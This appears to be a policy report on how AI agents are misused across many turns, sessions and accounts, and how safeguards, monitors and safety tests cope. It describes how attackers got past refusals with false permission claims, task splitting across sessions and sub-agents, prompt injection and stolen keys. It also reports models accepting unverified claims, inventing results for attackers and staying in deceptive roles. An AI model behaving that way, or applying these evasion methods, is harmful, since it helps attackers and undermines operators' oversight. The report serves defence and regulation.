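# Regulating adaptive, multi-turn misuse of AI agents compared with single-prompt misuse

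## How misuse by one prompt differs from misuse over many interactions

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as writing malware, running a fraud or getting help with a weapon. Many of the safeguards and rules against it are designed for a single exchange, in which one person makes one harmful request and the system should refuse. But people who misuse AI agents often spread the job over many requests, each of which may look harmless on its own. They sometimes use several accounts, and when a request fails they try another way.

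### Agents, turns, sessions and accounts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions over many steps towards a goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a web search or an order to send an email. The tool's output joins the conversation, which the model rereads before its next step. An agent can therefore send an email itself, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text and a human decides what to do with it.

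A turn is one message and its reply. A session is one continuous conversation or run, and an account covers all the sessions of one registered user. An account doesn't always correspond to one person, since one person can open five accounts and a company with a thousand employees may send all its traffic through one. With agents, a single turn can also include many actions, because one sentence from a user can set off fifty tool calls.

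In single-prompt misuse, one request is enough to show the harmful purpose, while in multi-turn misuse the purpose shows only across several turns, sessions or accounts. OpenAI tests its models on conversations of the second kind about self-harm and violence. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, typically no single message in these tests reveals what the user may intend, though the whole conversation can.

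### What each safeguard can read

Developers combine several safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from a research organisation that studies AI governance, sorts current practice into two methods that change the model (filtering its training data and training it further afterwards), two that apply while people use it (monitoring and access control), and tests before release. Each safeguard's effectiveness against multi-turn misuse depends heavily on how much information is available to it.

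Refusal training, the oldest layer of defence, uses feedback from people or other AI models to teach a model to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, describes this kind of training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The model has access only to the current session, including whatever its tools have returned, unless the operator supplies information from the user's other sessions. OpenAI now supplies some of this information. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more readily, and over a wider range of topics with both good and bad uses, when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk. The system card also describes a "safety context" that combines safety signals from multiple conversations.

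Filters are separate from the model. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. Most are classifiers, programs that score a text for harm. Some classifiers, known as probes, use the model's internal computations instead of the text. Filters can also trigger measures other than blocking. For example, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, can add instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects that a user may want spam or malware. Agents need a further check at the tool call, because that is how they take actions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls that apply while a model is in use, lists input, output and tool checks in OpenAI's kit for building agents. The developer of each application has to write the rules for these checks, so two agents built on the same model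 can have very different protection.

A monitor reads the traffic and flags anything suspicious. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, a monitor can use requests, replies, the conversation history, the user's past interactions, and the model's internal activity and written reasoning. A stateless monitor uses only the newest message, while a stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests or actions and uses it to judge new ones. After a flag, the operator can block the reply, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, go to the police. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better, but they are slow, and customers may not want strangers reading their work.

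Bans apply to accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (roughly one in ten) succeeded. The 11.4 million is not a count of people, because anyone who loses one account can try to open another. These figures also don't give a false-positive rate (the share of harmless users whom a measure wrongly flags), since most banned users never appealed and Anthropic does not break the bans down by offence.

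Access limits depend more on facts about the customer than on the content of requests. A developer can verify customers' identities, reserve some capabilities for approved users, cap the number of requests, or confine an agent to a sealed-off environment. OpenAI recommends identity verification, known as know-your-customer checks, to businesses that build on its models, though according to *Beyond Training* the platform does not enforce the advice.

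The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that evidence of how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.

### Length, action and adaptation

Discussions of agent misuse tend to conflate three properties. The interaction takes many turns (length), the system has tools that change something in the world (action), and the person adjusts the next attempt based on how a safeguard responds (adaptation). Each can occur without the others, and none is a sign of bad intent.

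Length, action and adaptation can each occur without the other two. When a retired teacher writes a family history with a chatbot over sixty messages, the conversation is long but involves no action or adaptation. When a patient tells an agent to move a dental appointment to Thursday, the agent acts on a single request by making one change in the clinic's booking system. A programmer might ask how to kill a child process, which is ordinary jargon for stopping a program that another program started. If an overcautious filter blocks the question, the programmer can adapt by opening a new session and asking how to "stop" it. Adaptation needs at least two attempts, but here each attempt is a session of one message.

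Suppose a bank hires a security tester to attack its own network. The tester runs an agent for a week, during which it logs in to machines and changes their settings. When the model declines a step, the tester attaches the contract and asks again. This work is legal and useful, but it has all three properties and may look very much like a real attack in the logs. Stricter safeguards affect people like this tester. When OpenAI strengthened its defences against adaptive attacks for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and the company acknowledged that harmless users could notice the friction.

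Length, action and adaptation each create a different problem. Safeguards that read one message at a time miss misuse spread over many messages. When an agent can act, its reply can look innocent while its tool call copies a customer database, and as Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data. A safeguard that copes with both length and action may still fail if it stays the same from week to week while the attacker learns.

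OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra only partly separate conversation length, attacker adaptation and agent actions. One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Another uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and a further group of tests scores the actions an agent takes as well as its final reply. The test with adaptive attackers varies length and adaptation at the same time, so OpenAI could not tell from a poor score which of the two caused it.

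### Task splitting

Task splitting means dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Research papers call it decomposition. Pramod and colleagues give a formal definition. Let h be a harmful aim, and let a user send the requests q₁, q₂, …, qₖ. The series is a decomposition attack when

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

In misuse over many interactions, the requests together achieve a harmful aim, but none does so alone. In single-prompt misuse, which the paper calls direct harm, at least one message achieves a harmful aim by itself, and a monitor needs no context to catch it.

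As a mild example, a student at a school that forbids AI-written essays might ask a chatbot for a thesis, then an outline, then an opening paragraph, and so on to the end. Together the responses make up a forbidden essay, though no single request produces one. A teacher who saw only the request for an outline would have little reason to object.

The same paper also defines this in terms of probability, where m is the newest message and τ is everything before it. In a well-made split, P(h | m) is close to zero while P(h | τ, m) approaches one. The evidence lies in how the messages relate to each other, so reading any single message more carefully will not reveal it. The harmful tasks in the paper's data were split into three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven. The definition still holds when the user mixes in unrelated, innocent requests, or when one agent hands each piece to a different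 sub-agent. In the latter case, no sub-agent's record contains the aim, so the record to check is that of the agent that assigned the pieces.

Real splits are messier than the formula suggests. In many of the paper's transcripts, which a language model generated, the agent took a plainly harmful step several requests before the one that completed the task, so a monitor that caught the earlier step would catch the attack before it was complete. A more serious limitation is that the formula describes a finished list of requests. It accounts for length but not adaptation, because it doesn't include refusals or what the attacker does next. The benchmark is also static, and its authors accept that a good score on it does not show robustness against an intentional adversary.

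### Malicious users and hijacked agents

In agent hijacking, the account holder is the victim rather than the adversary. An outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions may set the agent a new task, or they may feed it false information that leads it to mistake the wrong task for the right one and carry it out. Researchers usually call this prompt injection, which is a broader term than hijacking. OpenAI, for example, also uses it for "direct" injection, where users themselves try to override the developer's instructions.

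A hijack can be very short, because the whole instruction may arrive in one tool result. Account-level safeguards do little against it, because a ban punishes the victim and leaves the attacker free, and an identity check verifies someone who has done nothing wrong. Monitors can miss it too. When Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that judged the intent behind the conversation's tasks, it did barely better than chance on hijacked agents.

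An attacker who logs in with stolen credentials is indistinguishable at login from the real customer, who may have passed every identity check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports such thefts among recent cases of attempted misuse and describes them as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### Four questions to put to any measure

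Four questions bring these differences out, whether the measure is a piece of software, a company policy or a law:

1. Which unit does it judge: a message, a session, an account or a person?
2. What record does it keep of earlier activity?
3. What adversary do its designers assume?
4. How fast can they change it?

Whether developers should keep records of interactions is now a commercial dispute as well as a technical matter. Many businesses buy AI services on terms of zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no prompts or replies. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. Anthropic judged this inadequate for its most capable models. It has kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered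 Models*, on the ground that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests".

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty with the rule. Both companies have since announced a compromise in which the record stays in customer-controlled storage and automated systems search it for patterns. OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of activity, while Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer. Neither announcement explains how anyone would detect a pattern that spans two customers.

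The layers of defence differ considerably in how quickly they can be changed. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers made of written instructions to a language model as simple to set up and adjust. Specially trained classifiers take longer to develop, and probes generally need retraining for each new model version, though this is often quick. Laws change more slowly than any of these, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for assuming that a system's risks stay relatively stable over time.

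A simple chatbot filter scores each incoming message for harm, blocks it if the score is too high, and keeps no record of earlier messages. It may work very well against someone who openly asks for something harmful and gives up after a refusal. But if someone splits a harmful task into seven messages that each seem harmless on their own, the filter judges each one separately and lets them all through.

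A filter that judges each prompt separately also handles repetition poorly, because it treats every new attempt like the first. Anthropic describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter has a 99 percent chance of blocking each variation, independently of the rest, someone who sends 300 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, of getting at least one through. Real variations are not independent, so the true figure will differ.

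Giving the filter a memory costs money. If it rereads the whole conversation at every message, a session of 100 equally long messages requires 5,050 message readings instead of 100. But going without a memory can delay fixes. The operator may be able to rewrite the filter's instructions in an afternoon, but only after learning that an evasion exists. With no record of earlier attempts, the operator has to hear about it from someone else, such as an outside researcher or a victim.

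## What records of real attacks show about how agents are misused

People who attack with AI agents leave records in two places. The company that runs the model can log traffic on its servers, where its contracts allow that. Attackers often have logs too, because coding agents save prompts and actions on the machine where they run. AI companies' own reports rest mostly on server records. With these, a company can connect accounts that look unrelated, but it can't follow an attacker who moves to a competitor. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of logs from attackers' machines. Such logs can cover several companies' models, but they don't show what those companies noticed.

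### Logs from attackers' machines

The logs came from machines running coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Talos found people writing malicious software, expanding criminal businesses and looking for flaws in other people's systems. It describes about ten cases, and the attacker's purpose could have been recognized much earlier in some than in others.

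In one case, a person who knew little about programming asked a model to build a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The person said the tool was for testing the protection of a home network, and the model built it. Later in the same conversation, when the person asked for help fixing problems, it became clear that the traffic would come from Android televisions, nearly 2,000 of which the person already seemed to control. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already built the basic tool and given most of its help. At that point, the person may not yet have carried out any attack for money.

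Another person, experienced with email but not with code, used five sessions to build a bulk-mail system. It sent real messages to old addresses, drawn from tens of millions of records, to find out which still worked. When the person asked whether this was legal, the model pointed out that many recipients had never signed up with the sender, and it called the plan close to phishing. The person then made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. The dataset names contradicted this claim, but the model invented an explanation for them and dropped its objection. A longer memory would not have helped much, because the model already had the contradicting evidence. Nobody checked the claim until Talos did, and it found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 about the same website harvesting its users' address books.

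A French-speaking attacker was even less secretive, and wrote standing instructions for an agent that plainly described extracting credentials. The attacker used the agent to turn public research on a known web-server flaw into a system for collecting passwords and access keys. The system's target list had 9,180 internet hosts, and the recovered files contained data from 54 targets. Talos recovered no conversation in this case, so nobody knows whether the model ever objected.

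The clearest example of task splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks that the firm Oasis Security analysed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*). It divided each campaign among more than a dozen agents with separate roles and 15 numbered playbooks, one for each stage, and no agent was given the full objective. Over several months, the toolkit's users broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model refused anything.

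These cases need different remedies. A monitor that read all the agents' tasks together might catch Hephaestus, but it would add little in the French-speaking attacker's case, where one file revealed the purpose.

### How much the attacker's skill matters

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Its logs record many failures. The bulk-mail system never authenticated its messages properly, and the model spent much of its time fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. A junior security tester had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. A Chinese-speaking attacker's agent took more than 4,200 actions and found a way to watch recordings from live cameras without an account, but failed to take over the server. The skilled people behind Hephaestus had far more success.

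*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28).

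The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Talos judged whether the finished tools worked, while the Anthropic score measures how worrying the use of AI was. The score's designers state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A novice who asks an agent to move through a hospital's network can score high and still fail. For a safeguard, clumsy requests are therefore poor evidence of low risk, though the clumsiness may well limit the damage.

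### After a refusal

Talos found that attackers often got past safeguards with simple false claims of permission or ownership, or by splitting the work across sessions and files. It found no sophisticated tricks for getting past them. One fraudster stored a false claim of this kind in the agent's long-term memory, so that it applied to every later session. Another attacker tried at length to persuade a model, then switched to one without safeguards.

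Models held to some refusals. In the junior tester's 64 sessions, the model declined to run a dangerous exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and it recognised a form designed to steal employees' passwords. In other sessions, the same person briefly claimed ownership, and password attacks followed. Models also asked several apparent novices for proof of permission, and one model refused to change a live system whatever permission the user claimed.

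This inconsistency is understandable because security researchers do the same things for a living. Talos found one whose agent worked from a list of authorised targets and produced more than 40 orderly findings for a company that pays for such reports, and it considered this person legitimate. Talos could not tell whether some others were working for a client or had invented one to persuade the model, even though its analysts had far more time and context than any filter has.

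The AI companies' reports support the finding on task splitting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the developer split the work across later, smaller sessions. This account is more believable because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own product. However, the refusal rate comes from one attacker, and Anthropic gives no matching rate for the split requests.

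OpenAI's October 2025 report described a similar pattern, in which Russian-language users sought coding help step by step after the company's safeguards blocked their direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

The most methodical adversary in these records was an AI laboratory that Anthropic does not name in this case. It wanted Claude's written reasoning as training data for its own model. It sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to see which would expose that reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

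### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group built a framework around Claude Code that could attack several targets in parallel.

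The campaign went through these steps:

1. People chose a target and entered it into the framework. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.
2. The framework split the attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself.
3. The agents mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and prepared ways to exploit them.
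4. People reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
5. The agents collected passwords and used them to reach further systems, with human approval for the most sensitive ones.
6. The agents copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. People decided what to take out.

The agents also documented everything, so an attacker could resume an interrupted operation or hand it to a colleague. The framework kept track of the whole attack between sessions, while each agent saw mainly its own task.

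Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example in the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the person supervising it spent two to ten minutes.

The role-play got the attack started, but the attack's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. During that time the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect attacks earlier.

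The misuse became visible as a pattern of activity over time, and the response had to cover a group of accounts. The response came too late to prevent a handful of successful intrusions, which Anthropic confirmed. Evidence suggests that the attackers had also passed their access to other teams, which a ban on Claude accounts cannot undo. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown.

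GTG-1002 stood out because its agents chained attack techniques together and made decisions along the way with little human help. The number of techniques it used would not have singled it out. Guru and colleagues found that it used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, compared with a median of 16 per account in their study, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

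Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. People had to check the results, which took time. Defenders can't count on these errors to continue, because they came from a weakness of 2025 models, not a safeguard.

In an earlier case, one criminal did the work of a team with an AI agent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Some of them provided healthcare or emergency services. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

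This attacker directed the agent more closely than the espionage group did. The attacker also gave it a standing instruction file that combined a cover story about authorised testing with detailed attack methods, so much of the evidence was in a single document. Anthropic banned the accounts and then began to develop a classifier for this type of activity, but only after the attacker had already hit organisations.

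### How early a company can step in

Anthropic's 2026 cases suggest that some kinds of misuse leave a company more time to respond than others. In one break-in, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation would finish too late to stop an attack like this.

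Propaganda takes longer to do harm because its makers have to build an audience first. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic removed the account while most of the articles still had few real readers. It also caught a commercial surveillance platform for the Persian Gulf during its pilot, with no sign that its builders had used the later, more intrusive stages on real people.

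Banning an attacker's account does little once the attacker has a finished product. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a system that lets the state intelligence service monitor some 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the service was running the system on its own computers with a local model, so the ban cut off further engineering help but didn't stop the surveillance.

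In another case, a group in northern Yemen split the development of missile guidance software across many sessions so that no single session revealed the software's purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got far enough to test-fire a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group returned to Claude to find out why.

### When the account is the wrong unit

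Several attackers in the 2026 report treated accounts as disposable. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

A biology case shows that a single-message filter can lead to the discovery of wider misuse, and that account bans may not stop it. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The block led Anthropic to investigate and find a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer its services. The platform hid the content of its traffic by using a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the developer returned within days and later changed the platform to send sensitive biology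 requests to more permissive models. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm.

Other attackers used other people's accounts. A French-speaking activist collected exposed API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use an AI service at the customer's expense. The activist rotated among the keys, so that the attack traffic mixed with the rightful owners' traffic. The campaign ran on stolen keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. An account's history is hard to interpret in such a case because most of it may be the victim's legitimate work.

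Hijacking one AI system can give an attacker the credentials to misuse others. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the automated testing system of a company that sells AI services, and the system disclosed its credentials, including keys to several providers' models. The attacker used them to continue attacking that company and to attack unrelated targets, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, adapting the methods slightly to each.

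Some harm isn't visible in any single conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches but used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic judged that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money from it was visible within any exchange. In a few sampled exchanges, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

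### Which attacks get into the record

Talos studied only attackers who were careless enough to leave their logs exposed. More careful attackers may well be more skilled, including at evasion. Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't report how many attackers it covers or what share of requests the models refused, so its statement that safeguards offered little protection is a judgement about the cases it saw. The logs also may not show whether an AI company flagged an account. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products, so it has some interest in concluding that customers should not rely on the safeguards inside models.

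AI companies can only report the misuse that they or their partners caught, and there are presumably other cases that nobody reported. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases aren't typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. At least two of them began with outside tips. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about one in Kenya.

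This selection also affects the statistics. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33 percent in the first half of their study year to 56 percent in the second. They had picked the 832 accounts because the evidence on them was detailed enough to classify, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The figure describes a changing mix of banned accounts and does not measure how many users or sessions involve misuse. To estimate that, a company would need people to judge a random sample of all its traffic, and none of these reports does so.

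OpenAI and Google report broadly the same trend. In October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. That description is now somewhat dated because, although most attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report still use familiar methods, one group's agents, working continuously, found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Google has also identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes AI helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

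OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) adds that attackers seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages, so each company's report may describe only part of an operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes a move towards industrial-scale AI use, partly overcomes this limitation because it also draws on the work of Mandiant, Google's team for investigating break-ins. Those investigations start from a victim, so they can find attackers that no AI company had flagged.

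## Safety tests that allow one attempt and tests that allow many

Many of the attackers in these records kept trying after a refusal, but many safety tests give the attacker only one try at each task. These tests report the attack success rate, which is the share of tries that work. A low rate is less reassuring the more tries a real attacker gets, and the more the attacker can learn or change between them.

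### How a small risk grows with repetition

The earlier calculation for 300 variations of one prompt works for any number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. When p is small, an even chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, or 69 in this case. If a developer cuts p tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may stop a person typing prompts by hand but is little obstacle to an automated program. The AI laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests would have had about a 70 percent chance of at least one success even if each request had only a 1 in 10,000 chance.

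Some realistic values of p come from a public agent-hijacking competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing the attack. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, an attacker would need about 138 attempts for an even chance of success against the first model and 8 against the second. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

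Contestants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information. The number of attempts may also overstate the number of different attacks, because the researchers removed exact copies but counted reworded ones as new. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat one attack, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

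### Why the formula misses in both directions

The formula can be badly wrong when p is an average over tasks with different success rates. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. After CAISI tried each one 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent, whereas the formula gives almost 100 percent.

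For example, an attack that always works on one task and never works on another has an average success rate of 50 percent, whether it gets one attempt or a thousand. The same thing seems to happen in tests of what models can do. According to Girard (2026), in *Agents*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of expert cybersecurity tasks, and 90.5 percent across five attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts would have solved 99.8 percent.

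The formula gives too low an answer when attackers adapt, because learning from failures raises p. Staff from CAISI and UK AISI attacked an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks fairly well. They developed new attacks tailored to the agent on some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The most successful known attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the most successful new one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings that they weren't designed for.

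The formula gives too high a probability when the operator bans accounts, because bans cut the series of attempts short. Suppose the operator bans the account with probability b after each failed attempt. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned then succeeds on that account with probability p / (p + (1 − p)b). If p is 1 percent and b is 5 percent, this is about 17 percent, compared with 63 percent for 100 attempts without bans. But an attacker who opens five accounts that the operator fails to connect has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding on at least one.

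### An attacker that remembers

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which only the attacker has access to earlier rounds. The attacker and defender are both language models. In each round, the attacker receives its own earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, then writes a new attempt. The defender starts a fresh session every round. This resembles a user opening a new conversation after each refusal on a service that evaluates each session separately.

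The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the defender is a coding assistant with access to a previous user's password, and the attacker tries to make it reveal the password. In another, the defender decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker controls the paper authors' reply to the reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. Each contest ended at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds, and the average contest lasted under seven minutes.

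The researchers then calculated what the success rate would have been if they had counted only the first few rounds:

| Rounds counted | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found no failures in two of the three models. The overall failure rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing. The limit also affects which model looks safest. GPT-5.4 has the lowest rate at ten rounds and Opus has the lowest at fifteen, though the difference between them is small and could be due to chance.

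The rise seems to come partly from learning, not from repetition alone. Attackers succeeded in the first round in three of 945 contests. By the formula, repetition alone at that rate would give about 5 percent after 15 rounds, but attackers reached 11.4 percent. Three successes are too few to prove much, but a separate experiment on three scenarios gives stronger evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

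Giving the defender a memory had a less clear effect, and these results don't establish that it protects a model in general. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, a defender that kept the whole conversation lost 17 of 54 contests, while one that started afresh lost 31. But almost all of the improvement came from one scenario about meeting notes, and the attacker's instructions wrongly described the defender as having no memory. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for a continuing conversation, the attacker did worse overall, but it beat the defender with a memory in 8 of 54 contests and the one without in only 2 of 54.

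The three attackers' pooled results contained 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs against each defender as the best single attacker's results. The pooled results also came from three times as many contests, so it's unclear whether the variety of attackers or the extra contests explains the increase. Even so, a tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have found just 3 of the 25 successful inputs against Opus.

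One simple defence in the study was to add a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. In 540 contests across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 40.7 to 25.9 percent. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false authority, but made no difference when the attacker was after the previous user's password (18 successes in 45 contests with and without it). In a small check on harmless questions, the defenders were about as helpful as before. Nobody knows whether the gain would last against an attacker with weeks to work on it.

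Jain and colleagues' defenders had no tools, so a "success" meant that the defender produced forbidden text or made a wrong decision, not that it took a real action. Most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had only five contests. Larger follow-ups confirmed that average rates can hide opposite weaknesses. With 60 contests per defender, Opus leaked the password 38 times and never accepted the bad paper, while Gemini leaked the password 12 times and accepted the paper 47 times.

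*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of 15 closed models, reports attack success rates of 2.2 to 64.9 percent in single-turn tests and 7.9 to 88.3 percent in multi-turn tests. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently.

Replaying saved attacks is a poor substitute for testing against a live attacker. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences without letting the attacker change them. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67 percent of trials, but on a different model in only 12 percent. Most of the successful transfers were from GPT-5.4 to Gemini, and hardly any went the other way. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a similar pattern among the human contestants' attacks, which tended to transfer from robust models to weaker ones. A developer therefore learns little when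 its model passes a test made of attacks on a weaker model.

### Attempts that leave traces

An attacker can also improve the attacking agent between attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that safety assessments should account for this. They tested an agent built on an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high school students. In these exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.

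The researchers considered five things an adversary could do without outside help:

1. run the agent again on the same exercise
2. allow it more steps in each run
3. let the model rewrite its own instructions after a failed run
4. train the model on its own successful runs
5. let the model redesign the program around it, including how it plans and uses tools

The agent's initial success rate was 58 percent on a single run. With a budget of eight hours on one high-end processor, which cost less than $36, the best option raised the rate by more than 40 percent relative to that baseline. Part of the gain comes from repetition, because the baseline counts one run and the improved figure counts a success in any of several. But rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than running the agent again unchanged, so what an adversary can do depends on more than the number of runs.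 Training also helped, even though the team had only 33 successful runs to train on.

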